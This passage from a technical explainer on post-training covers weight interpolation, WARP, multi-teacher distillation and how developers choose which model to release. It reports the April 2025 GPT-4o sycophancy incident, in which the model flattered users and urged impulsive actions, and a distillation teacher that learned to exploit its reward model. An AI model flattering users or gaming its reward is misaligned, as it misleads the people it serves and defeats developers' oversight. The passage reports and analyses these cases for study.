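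The ordinary penalty also worked unreliably across models. On InternVL3.5-1B it reduced the largest loss from 56.6% to 25.6%, but on Gemma 4 E2B the loss was 52.7% with the penalty and 13.4% without it. Most of these figures come from single runs. Kumar and colleagues also found much less forgetting in four text-only models, so the danger may be greatest for models that process images.

### Interpolating after training

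The simplest way to pull a finished model back is to interpolate its weights with those of the initial model. Wortsman and colleagues introduced this method for image classifiers in 2022 under the name WiSE-FT. For an initial model θ₀ and a trained model θ₁ with task vector τ, the result is

$$\theta_\eta = (1-\eta)\,\theta_0 + \eta\,\theta_1 = \theta_0 + \eta\,\tau$$

The share η determines how much of the training remains. According to *Model Merging*, developers often use such merges to recover general skills, but researchers have studied the practice less systematically. The thesis mentions restoring instruction following in models fine-tuned for robotics or analyzing animal sounds.

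Interpolating log-probabilities instead of weights makes the link with the KL penalty exact. Suppose a developer mixes the initial and trained policies with share η for the trained one:

$$\log \pi_\eta(y) = (1-\eta)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \eta \log \pi^*(y) + \text{constant}$$

If the trained policy is the optimum for penalty β, its log-probability is log π_ref(*y*) + *r*(*y*)/β plus a constant. Substituting this gives

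$$\pi_\eta(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta\, r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the best policy for a penalty of strength β/η. Keeping half of the training has exactly the same effect as training from the start with twice the penalty. In the two-answer example, β = 0.5 gave the better answer a probability of 88%. Mixing with η = 0.5 is equivalent to β = 1, which lowers that probability to *e*/(*e* + 1), or 73%. Averaging the starting and trained models' probabilities directly would give 69%.

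The result applies to the probabilities of whole responses. A system that mixes the two models' predictions one token at a time has to rescale the probabilities after every token, so it only approximates the formula. It also has to run both models, which roughly doubles the computation for each answer.

Interpolating weights gives a single model but adds another approximation. When the weights change only slightly, a network's raw output scores change almost in proportion, so half the weight change produces about half the change in log-probabilities. Larger changes can break this proportionality. As a toy example, suppose one weight θ gives the better of two answers log-odds of θ². Training moves θ from 0 to 1.41, which raises the log-odds from 0 to 2 and the probability from 50% to 88%. At the halfway point, θ is 0.71 and the log-odds are 0.5 rather than 1, so the probability is 62% instead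 of 73%.

Interpolation still has the practical advantage of other merges: trying another balance takes no further training.

### WARP

WARP, which Google DeepMind researchers published in June 2024, combines the KL penalty with two kinds of merging. It first replaces the fixed reference model with an exponential moving average of the policy's weights. After each training step, the reference moves 1% of the way toward the current policy. After 500 steps, the initial model's share of the average is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

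With a moving reference, the penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it can move. In the two-answer example with β = 0.5, the optimum for the initial reference is 88%. If the reference then catches up with the policy, the next optimum is 98%, and the one after that is 99.8%, so the policy no longer settles at a permanent compromise. BOND similarly uses a moving reference, repeatedly training a model to imitate the best of two responses from a recent version of itself. Two such rounds correspond to the best of four responses from the original model.

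In Ramé and colleagues' experiments with a fixed reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 with β = 0.1 and about −0.46 with β = 0.01. The moving reference eventually gave higher rewards than either, and at high reward levels the model diverged less than it did with the fixed references.

WARP then merges several policies trained from the same starting point on the same reward. Ramé and colleagues changed only the order of the prompts between runs, yet the resulting task vectors were almost perpendicular. This makes ordinary averaging shrink the update. If *M* perpendicular task vectors all have length *l*, the length of their average is

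$$\Big\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\tau_i\Big\| = \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{M\,l^2} = \frac{l}{\sqrt{M}}$$

The average of two models is therefore 71% as far from the initial model as the models being averaged, and the average of five is 45% as far. Linear merging brings the result closer to the initial model even when that model is not part of the merge.

Spherical interpolation avoids this shrinkage. For two task vectors at an angle Ω, it gives

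$$\theta_{\text{slerp}} = \theta_0 + \frac{\sin[(1-\lambda)\Omega]}{\sin \Omega}\,\tau_1 + \frac{\sin[\lambda\Omega]}{\sin \Omega}\,\tau_2$$

With Ω = 90° and λ = 0.5, both coefficients are 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the merged update is as long as the originals. WARP does this separately for each of the network's 28 layers. Ramé and colleagues found that spherical merging gave higher rewards than linear merging but slightly more KL divergence, as its longer updates would suggest.

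The merge preserves the length of the update, but WARP then shortens it by interpolating from the merged model toward the initial one. It usually uses η = 0.3, which keeps 30% of the update. As η fell, the KL divergence fell proportionally more than the reward. The interpolated models also had higher rewards than the individual training runs at the same divergence. WARP then uses the interpolated model as the initial model for another round of training, merging and interpolation.

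Ramé and colleagues ran five rounds on Gemma 7B, training two policies per round with β = 0.1. Each policy trained for 9,000 steps in the first round, 7,000 in the next two and 5,000 in the last two. The table compares the model from the third round with Gemma 7B 1.1, then Google's latest release of that model.

| Benchmark | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP, round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
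| MATH (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MBPP (programming) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Big-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 56.4 | 57.6 |

These gains do not measure the effect of merging alone, because the two models came from different training efforts. Side-by-side tests against Mistral's Mixtral model give a closer comparison. On a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, the policy trained only with a moving reference scored 0.07, and the policy from one full round of WARP scored 0.13 with twice as much training.

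Repeating the procedure soon stopped improving the scores against Mixtral, which were 0.16, 0.18, 0.16 and 0.17 in the next four rounds. The shorter training in the last two rounds may explain part of this. The trade-off between reward and KL divergence kept improving, although more slowly, so the later gains on the reward model did not carry over to the comparison with Mixtral.

Google used the approach in Gemma 3, a released model. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Kamath et al., 2025) describes a reinforcement learning stage based on improved versions of BOND, WARP and WARM (the method for averaging reward models). It reports large gains over Gemma 2 in mathematics, chat, instruction following and multilingual tasks. Gemma 3 also learned from a larger teacher model, so these gains cannot be credited to WARP alone.

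### Newer tests against forgetting

More recent experiments show that interpolation can restore old abilities but also remove much of the new skill. *MemSFT* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on biology tasks, which raised its average score on them from 6.6 to 32.1. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 85.7 to 44.0. Interpolating with η = 0.4 restored the IFEval score to 85.4 but lowered the biology score to 19.1, leaving about half of the original gain. With η = 0.2, almost none of the gain remained.

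Thede and colleagues found the same trade-off when they used TIES to merge models trained on legal data with their original versions. Giving the original model more weight made the merged model forget less but perform worse on legal tasks. Training only small add-on modules led to a similar trade-off.

Kumar and colleagues tested interpolation after reinforcement learning. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on a navigation task with GSPO, a variant of GRPO, and then tried nine values of η. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in percent.

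| Share of training kept (η) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 3.5 | 12.5 | 19.9 | 55.3 | 71.5 | 65.6 | 64.7 | 78.7 |
| Counting objects | 82.5 | 82.3 | 82.1 | 78.6 | 74.1 | 72.5 | 71.1 | 71.3 |
| Questions about real-world photos | 58.4 | 57.4 | 51.2 | 38.3 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 59.5 | 59.2 |

No interpolated model matched the fully trained one on navigation. The best reached 71.5%, but it had lost most of the counting ability that full training removed. CFA, which restrained the model during training, reached 87.0% on navigation and 79.6% on counting.

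Interpolating weights also departed clearly from the ideal formula here. When a developer mixes log-probabilities, the average reward changes with η at a rate of Var(*r*)/β. This rate is never negative, so keeping more of the training cannot reduce the average reward. With interpolated weights, however, navigation accuracy fell by almost 7 points between η = 0.6 and η = 0.9. On photo questions, the halfway model scored about 20 points lower than both the initial and the trained model, so merging can damage an ability that training left intact.

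The experiments behind *Thomson* give more encouraging results. Its developers started with open-weight models already fine-tuned for conversation and trained them further on up to 200 billion tokens of mostly specialized text. This gave the models new knowledge but eroded their general abilities. They tried to limit the damage with low learning rates, shorter runs and small add-on modules, but each also weakened the new knowledge to a similar extent.

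The developers varied the learning rate tenfold and the amount of text from 20 to 200 billion tokens, then merged each resulting model with the earlier one in different proportions. After the same further post-training, the best models came from strong training followed by a merge that gave the newly trained model only a small weight. They outperformed more gently trained models on both specialized and general tests. The final models still showed mild forgetting in coding.

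These results are compatible with the trade-offs in the other experiments. After training, changing η trades new skills for old ones. But a developer can also change how long the model trains before the merge, and a long run merged with a small η can be better than a short run merged with a large one. Ramé and colleagues also found this in reinforcement learning, where longer training with a smaller η gave higher rewards even at low KL divergence.

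Developers can also keep more of the fine-tuning in some layers than in others. In *LiNeS*, Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024) shrink the update most in the first layers of a network, which tend to hold general features, and leave it almost intact in the last ones. They fine-tuned an image classifier on each of eight tasks in turn. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy on the chosen task from 48.3% to 90.5% but lowered it on the other seven from 48.3% to 38.0%. The layer-by-layer correction brought accuracy on the other seven back up to 48.0% and reduced accuracy on the chosen task only slightly, to 90.3%. The method also improved merges of language models trained on different rewards, but the paper's main evidence on forgetting comes from image classifiers.

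## Distilling specialist models into one

Developers can also combine specialists through their predictions instead of their rewards or weights. In multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), several trained specialists teach one student model. The student writes a response to each prompt, and training moves its token probabilities toward those of the specialist for that prompt's domain.

The Chinese company Xiaomi introduced MOPD in *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), and other developers soon adopted it. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models that use it. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2. Microsoft instead fine-tuned MAI-Thinking-1 on text that its specialists wrote. MOPD takes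 far more computing time than such fine-tuning, and experimental results are mixed on whether it gives a better model.

### How the student learns

Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on general examples. They then train several copies with reinforcement learning, each in one domain such as mathematics or software engineering. The team training each copy can choose its own rewards and restart a failed run without affecting the others. The developers then freeze these specialists and train one more copy of the fine-tuned model, called the student.

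For a prompt *x*, the student writes a response *y*. The teacher for that domain, π_T, writes nothing. It processes the student's response and gives its own next-token probabilities at every position. Training lowers the loss

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_t\Big], \qquad D_t = \sum_{v} \pi_\theta(v)\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(v) - \log \pi_T(v)\big]$$

The average is over prompts and the student's responses, *n* is the number of tokens in a response, and *v* runs over the vocabulary. Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the tokens before position *t*. *D*ₜ is the KL divergence of the student from the teacher at position *t*, which researchers call the reverse KL because the student comes first. The KL penalty has the same form, with the initial model replacing the teacher.

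Suppose the student has written "7 × 8 =" and gives "54" a probability of 0.6 and "56" 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.02 and 0.98. The divergence at this position is about 1.68.

A cheaper version looks only at the token the student actually wrote and uses the log-ratio as that token's advantage:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

Writing "54" gives an advantage of −3.40 and writing "56" gives +0.90. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so one mistake also lowers the probability of the correct steps around it, whereas distillation can penalize the mistake specifically.

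In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses because it will have to continue its own text once deployed. Fine-tuning on a teacher's responses trains the student only in situations that the teacher reaches. If the teacher never writes "7 × 8 = 54", the student gets no practice in recovering from that mistake, and one error can lead to others. Researchers call this mismatch between training and deployment exposure bias. When the student writes the responses, it makes its mistakes during training and learns how the teacher would continue from them.

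### Matching a teacher is not maximizing a reward

This loss contains no reward. It reaches its minimum of zero when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, including those for wrong answers. If a teacher answers a question correctly 70% of the time, a student that does so 80% of the time has a higher loss than an exact copy of the teacher.

The specialists' rewards still influence the student indirectly. If a specialist had reached the best policy for its reward under a KL penalty, a student that matched it would have that policy too. Training stops before real specialists reach that policy, and many are trained without the penalty, so this is at best approximately true.

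*When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) shows that moving a student closer to its teacher can lower the student's reward. Suppose the teacher solves a problem by algebra. The student succeeds 60% of the time by trying numbers, but only 20% of the time after starting with algebra. Distillation makes the algebraic opening more likely, which lowers the student's success rate until it also learns to finish the algebra. The paper proposes weighting each token by its effect on the student's own expected reward.

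### A controlled comparison

*MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of combining mathematics, instruction following and software engineering in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model. Every method started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, and the specialist models came from separate GRPO runs.

The specialists improved by very different amounts, so Ma and colleagues used a normalized score:

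$$\tilde{s} = \frac{s - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{specialist}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

A score of 0 means the distilled student is no better than the starting checkpoint, and 1 means it is as good as the specialist. In software engineering, the checkpoint solved 35.8% of the test problems, the specialist 51.2% and the student 50.4%. The student gained 14.6 percentage points over the checkpoint, compared with the specialist's 15.4, for a score of 0.95.

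| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| Fine-tuning on teachers' responses | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| Reinforcement learning in sequence | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
| Plain weight averaging | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |

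Distillation performed best overall, without falling far behind in any domain. The sequential run trained on instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering, and its mathematics scores fell during the last stage. Plain averaging probably did poorly largely because it applies only a third of each specialist's task vector.

The distilled model's lead over mixed reinforcement learning is less secure than it looks from the averages. About 60% of it comes from software engineering, where the distilled model solved 50.4% of 500 problems and the mixed model solved 48.8%. That is a difference of 8 problems, with one attempt at each.

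Performance also levelled off sooner with distillation, after about 25,000 responses in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while mixed training needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. But training the specialists had already used about as many responses as mixed training, so distillation did not reduce the total.

A stronger teacher can give worse results. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model with a different training history, the average score fell to 0.60 and the student's mathematics did not improve. With a version of the loss that covers the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and mathematics accuracy fell below 1%. That version had worked almost as well as the single-token one when the teacher came from the student's own starting checkpoint. The larger model's initial divergence from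 the student was 0.19 per token, compared with 0.04 for the specialist.

Ma and colleagues also repeated the procedure, training new mathematics and instruction specialists from the distilled student and then distilling those specialists. This raised the average score to 0.986.

### Distillation in released models

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* compares Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter student model with the best teacher for each of 12 benchmarks. The student scored higher on eight, mostly by less than one point, and lower on four. The largest losses were 6.3 points on BrowseComp, a test of web research, and 3.9 points on creative writing. On five of the benchmarks, the best "teacher" was the student itself before distillation, so the aim in those areas was only to preserve its existing performance.

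MiMo-V2-Flash is a partial exception to the rule that the student only matches its teachers. By default, its developers add a scaled reward-based advantage to the teacher's log-ratio. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), the later MiMo-V2.5 does the same so that the student can exceed its teachers. It also uses a frozen copy of the student as one of the teachers, which limits drift much as a KL penalty does.

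In the loss that *DeepSeek-V4* gives for its distillation stage, which entirely replaced mixed reinforcement learning, each of the more than ten specialists has a weight:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

The weight *w*ᵢ typically reflects how important the developers consider specialist *E*ᵢ. The student is supposed to follow the specialist relevant to each task, because two specialists that answer the same prompt differently would pull it toward a compromise.

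DeepSeek's developers found the single-token version of the loss noisy and often unstable, so they compute the divergence over the full vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens. Storing that many probabilities for every position and teacher would take too much memory. They save the output of each teacher's last layer instead and reconstruct the probabilities as needed during the student's training.

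DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for three levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty. The student learned all three as modes with different response formats. Users can therefore choose a mode for each task, and the developers did not have to settle on one balance between accuracy and brevity.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model with just two teachers. An agentic expert specializes in reasoning, coding and using tools, and an alignment expert in helpfulness, safety and conversation. For each response, the training system picks a teacher at random with probabilities that depend on the type of task:

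| Type of task | Agentic expert | Alignment expert |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, coding and search | 100% | 0% |
| Tool use that needs both experts' skills | 60% | 40% |
| Instruction following and long documents | 50% | 50% |
| Conversation and safety | 0% | 100% |

Beam's developers used no reward during distillation. They first fine-tuned the student on both experts' training examples and on responses the experts had written. Fine-tuning alone did not bring the student up to the experts' level, but the developers found it important for reaching that level after distillation. The final student scored higher than the better expert on 11 of 15 benchmarks. It fell furthest behind on DeepSWE, a programming test, by 3.2 points. Since distillation trained the student only to imitate the experts, its gains over them probably come from the fine-tuning, from skills learned from the other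 expert, or from chance.

Distillation does not remove every conflict between objectives, because a single specialist can be trained on several. The alignment expert's main reward came from a language model that compared responses on nine qualities, including correctness, focus and tone, and the developers subtracted a penalty for length. After training on customer-service tasks, the expert began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations, so the developers penalized that too. In the first version of the recipe, the expert's conversation quality peaked early and then collapsed as it learned to exploit the reward model.

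A student with two teachers might also switch between two personalities depending on the prompt, which Reflection calls "split-braining". The company tested for this by placing hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts. The models reasoned about as well as usual, but the two sets of habits had not fully blended. The models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and they needed stronger conversational cues before they behaved like the alignment expert.

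### How much each teacher counts

Even when each prompt is assigned a specialist teacher, the teacher whose feedback varies most has the most influence on the student unless the developer corrects for it, as with summed rewards in GRPO. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports that feedback on instruction following varied several times more than feedback on mathematics and dominated the updates. The student gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage and did no better overall than a student taught by the best single specialist. Dividing each domain's feedback by its measured spread helped, mainly by reducing the influence of instruction following. Fixed weights close to the ones this produced worked about as well.

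Response length can act as another hidden weight. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its student's responses averaged 1,100 tokens on perception tasks and 5,500 on general reasoning. A loss averaged over all tokens in a batch, like Beam's, would give reasoning five times the weight of perception for the same number of responses. Averaging within each response first, as Ma and colleagues do, avoids this.

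### Cheaper methods with careful tuning

Xie and colleagues question whether distillation on the student's own text is worthwhile. They trained four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in two settings. The first setting combined specialists in mathematics, instruction following and database tasks, and the second combined three specialists in multi-step tasks such as online shopping. They tuned each method separately and measured the share of the specialists' gains that it recovered. The table shows the results for the largest and smallest models, in percent.

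| Method | Qwen3-8B, varied skills | Qwen3-8B, multi-step tasks | Qwen3-1.7B, varied skills | Qwen3-1.7B, multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPD | 97.9 | 99.3 | 96.9 | 96.8 |
| Fine-tuning on teachers' responses | 98.2 | 99.0 | 94.7 | 98.3 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 102.3 | 100.3 | 92.3 | 101.9 |
| Best weight merge | 98.9 | 99.0 | 86.2 | 88.3 |

Merging recovered 99.0% of the gains on average for the 8-billion-parameter model but only 87.3% for the smallest. Mixed reinforcement learning matched or exceeded the specialists in three of these four cases. Distillation and fine-tuning gave similar results, but for the larger model distillation took 383 GPU-hours in the first setting and 416 in the second, while fine-tuning took 26 and 18. Most of the distillation time went into generating the student's responses. The fine-tuning figures exclude the one-time generation of the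 teachers' responses.

Fine-tuning may have done so much worse in Ma and colleagues' comparison partly because of how it was tuned. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the choice of learning rate alone changed fine-tuning's validation scores by up to 11.3 points. Keeping only the teachers' successful responses raised its recovery by another 6.5 to 7 points. They also reran four other published comparisons, and distillation's lead shrank in each. In Open-MOPD, the only one with several specialists trained from the student's own checkpoint, the published scores were 31.2 for distillation and 25.7 for fine-tuning, compared with 32.6 and 32.1 after tuning and filtering. Three of the reruns, including this one, used the test benchmarks for tuning, which may inflate both methods' scores.

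When the teachers were larger than the student, training on the student's own text (MOPD) preserved other abilities better than fine-tuning did. With 8-billion-parameter teachers in the multi-step setting, the 1.7-billion-parameter student gained 99.3% of the teachers' improvement from fine-tuning and 73.3% from MOPD, but its scores on unrelated tasks fell by 14.8 points after fine-tuning and by 3.3 after MOPD.

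### Merging as approximate distillation

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, explain why merging can do so well. Let φ_d be the weights of the specialist for domain *d*. At θ = φ_d, the student's divergence from that specialist is zero. It can't go any lower, so its slope there is zero as well. Its curvature is the Fisher information matrix *F*_d, which measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the model's probabilities. If *p*_d is the domain's share of the training, the distillation loss is approximately

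$$J(\theta) \approx \frac12 \sum_d p_d\,(\theta - \varphi_d)^\top F_d\,(\theta - \varphi_d)$$

Setting the gradient to zero gives the minimum:

$$\theta^* = \Big(\sum_d p_d F_d\Big)^{-1} \sum_d p_d F_d\,\varphi_d$$

This is the Fisher merge, a weighted average that researchers proposed in 2022 for other reasons. It gives each specialist the most influence over the parameters that matter most to its own predictions. To second order, the merge therefore directly solves the problem that distillation solves by training.

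The approximation is good only if the specialists are close together. Suppose one weight θ is the log-odds of "yes" on prompts from two equally common domains. If *p* is the probability of "yes", the Fisher information is *p*(1 − *p*), and the true minimum of the distillation loss lies halfway between the specialists.

| Specialists' log-odds | Fisher merge | True minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.2 |
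| 0 and 3 | 0.46 | 1.5 |

In the second row, the specialist at θ = 3 outputs "yes" about 95% of the time. Its probabilities barely change when θ changes slightly, so the merge gives it too little weight.

A full Fisher matrix for a model with 3 billion parameters would have 9 × 10¹⁸ entries, so Liu and colleagues consider only combinations of the task vectors and choose the coefficients that minimize the worst mismatch in any domain. Merging the 3-billion-parameter Open-MOPD specialists this way gave an average score of 32.52, compared with 30.93 for the published distilled student. However, Xie and colleagues raised distillation's score on the same specialists to 32.6, so merging may only match well-tuned distillation.

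Further distilling the merged model on all domains together lowered its score. Training separately on mathematics, the domain with the largest mismatch, and adding back part of that update raised the score to 33.03.

### When specialists have drifted apart

Most of these experiments use specialists trained with reinforcement learning, which tends to keep their behavior close to the starting checkpoint. Liang and colleagues at the Chinese video company Kuaishou studied six specialists that had first gone through large-scale fine-tuning. The table shows the share of the specialists' average gain that each method recovered.

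| Method | Gain recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teachers' correct responses | 10.7 |
| Plain MOPD | 30.0 |
| Best weight merge (TIES) | 42.3 |
| Full recipe | 97.0 |

These percentages make small differences look large, because the specialists were only 3.6 points better than the starting model on average. Even so, plain distillation lowered the student's score on one of the six skills, multi-step business tasks, from 72.9 to 69.3.

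The full recipe combines merging with distillation, starting the student from an equal average of the original model and all the specialists. This merged model is mediocre on its own, but its most likely next tokens overlap more with its teachers'. The student then trains mainly on prompts that a specialist solves but the original model does not. Each teacher counts equally, and a frozen copy of the merged model serves as an extra teacher to limit drift. A short final stage repeats the process for skills that still lag.

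*No Pain, More Gain* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure with a 4-billion-parameter model and five specialists. Plain MOPD recovered 42.8% of the gains. The student almost matched the finance specialist, which was trained with reinforcement learning, but learned very little from the tool-use specialist, which was trained with fine-tuning. Its tool-use score rose from 5.3% to 7.9%, while the specialist scored 66.7%.

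Kim and colleagues then started distillation from a merged model. Whenever a skill lagged during distillation, they added a small multiple of that specialist's task vector. This recovered 86.9% of the gains. Adding the same total multiples only after plain distillation recovered 23.3%, so the merge helped by giving distillation a better starting point rather than by repairing its result.

### Skills beyond the training prompts

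A student model can match its teachers on familiar tasks and still get worse at others. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B students on mathematics problems. Across several datasets and types of teacher, the students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on tests similar to the training problems. On harder competition problems, they scored 2% to 16% below the model they had started from.

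The way the tests were sorted exaggerates this contrast. A test counted as familiar only if every specialist kept more than 97% of the original model's score on it, so at least one specialist had become worse on every "unfamiliar" test. But the teachers caused only part of the loss. Students of Qwen3-32B, which was generally better than the original model on these tests, still scored 3.7% below the original model on the harder problems.

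Students also had trouble combining skills from different teachers. In one experiment, a student learned coding from one teacher and handling long documents from another, and improved on tests of each. But on coding questions about long documents, it scored 44%, the same as the original model, while the two teachers scored 50% and 58%. Across three such pairs of skills, students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher on the combined tasks.

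These problems also occur without distillation. In the mathematics experiments, mixed reinforcement learning lost 15.7 points on the harder problems, while MOPD lost 11.2, although Wang and colleagues did not tune the balance between tasks for either method. Broader training prompts helped the student taught by Qwen3-32B, which beat the original model on all five tests after Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the simple school problems with more varied mathematics.

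Mixed reinforcement learning did better than distillation in one artificial task, where a tiny model had to combine two arithmetic operations it had practiced only separately. The distilled students levelled off at 80% to 90% accuracy, and the model trained on rewards later overtook them. Wang and colleagues suggest that checked answers can correct a model where its teachers are wrong, whereas a student trained only to match its teachers has no independent signal of what is correct.

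## Choosing which candidate model to release

Training, merging and distillation usually leave a developer with several finished models, which differ in their data, their merging coefficients or the point at which training stopped. The developer tests these candidates and releases one. The choice changes no weights, but it is still a step of optimization, because it searches a set of *n* models for the one that does best:

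$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_{\theta_i \in \{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n\}} S(\theta_i) \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_j(\theta_i) \ge c_j \text{ for every } j$$

Here *S* combines the qualities that the developer trades off against one another, though often nobody writes *S* down. Each *g*ⱼ is the score on a test that can block a release, and *c*ⱼ is the pass mark for that test. When choosing a model, the developer can use evidence that is hard to turn into a gradient, such as a trial with customers or an expert's feeling that something is wrong.

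### Pass marks and weights

Suppose a developer has three candidates with these scores:

| Candidate | Usefulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 |
| B | 80 | 80 |
| C | 74 | 90 |

With a weight of 0.7 on usefulness and 0.3 on safety, A wins with 84. With equal weights, C wins with 82. If the developer instead requires a safety score of at least 75 and then picks the most useful remaining model, A is excluded and B wins. No weighted sum would choose B, because B beats A only if the weight on usefulness is below 0.5 and beats C only if that weight is above 0.625.

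Weights determine how much extra usefulness can make up for lower safety. With equal weights, A could overtake C by raising its usefulness above 94, but under a pass mark for safety, A would fail however useful it was. Safety above the mark doesn't count, so B would still win if C's safety score rose to 100. When a developer can vary a model smoothly, some set of weights often leads to the same optimum as a given pass mark, but a developer choosing among three finished models can't make such adjustments.

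Measurement error matters most when a candidate's true score is close to the pass mark. If a candidate's true safety score is 74 and the test has a standard error of 2 points, the candidate passes a mark of 75 about 31% of the time. If a developer tests five such candidates and their errors are independent, there is an 84% chance that at least one passes.

In early 2025, OpenAI reviewed ChatGPT updates using both tests that a model had to pass and evidence that people weighed. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model. OpenAI said it used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. It used scores in mathematics, coding, chat and personality to estimate general usefulness. Staff who knew the Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, also spent time talking to each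 candidate. A small share of users then tried the candidate in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on different groups of people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI often tests many small changes to its training separately and then combines them into one updated model. For the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the changes included better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy, because such feedback can favor agreeable answers.

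The combined model's scores on the standard tests generally looked good, including those for behavior, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but it was not on the list of things to look for in hands-on testing, and no release test measured it. Some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the testers' impressions alone. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

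The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident.

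OpenAI responded by changing how it weighs different objectives and what can block a release. In its first statement, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In a longer account the same week, it made hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to acting on rough measurements or testers' impressions even when A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

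Adding a new reward can reduce the influence of existing rewards even if their weights stay the same. Suppose the primary reward has a weight of 1 and the other rewards have a combined weight of 0.5. If all the rewards vary equally, the primary reward makes up two thirds of the total effective weight. Adding another reward with a weight of 0.5 lowers that share to one half.

Changes that look harmless separately can also have a combined effect larger than the sum of their individual effects. In a made-up example, a model agrees with a user's false belief 1.8% of the time (log-odds of −4), and three changes to its training each raise the log-odds by 1. Any one of them raises the rate to 4.7%, an increase of about 3 points that a small test could easily miss. All three together raise it to 27%. Only a test of the combined model can reveal this. OpenAI did test its own combined model, but not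 for sycophancy.

The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because it measured much the same thing. It tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. A model trained to win approval should do well on these measures whether it helps people or flatters them. The Model Spec already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI had no release test for it, so the rule could affect the decision only through the testers' impressions, which OpenAI overruled.

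The evidence about what went wrong is stronger for the review than for the training. OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". Neither of OpenAI's statements compares versions of the model trained with and without the thumbs-up reward, so how much that reward contributed is unknown.

### How much better the winner looks

A candidate can come first because it is better or because it was lucky on the test. Suppose *n* candidates are equally good, and each one's measured score is its true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard error *s*. The highest measured score then exceeds the true score by *m*ₙ*s* on average, where *m*ₙ is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution:

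| Number of candidates | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate, in standard errors | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

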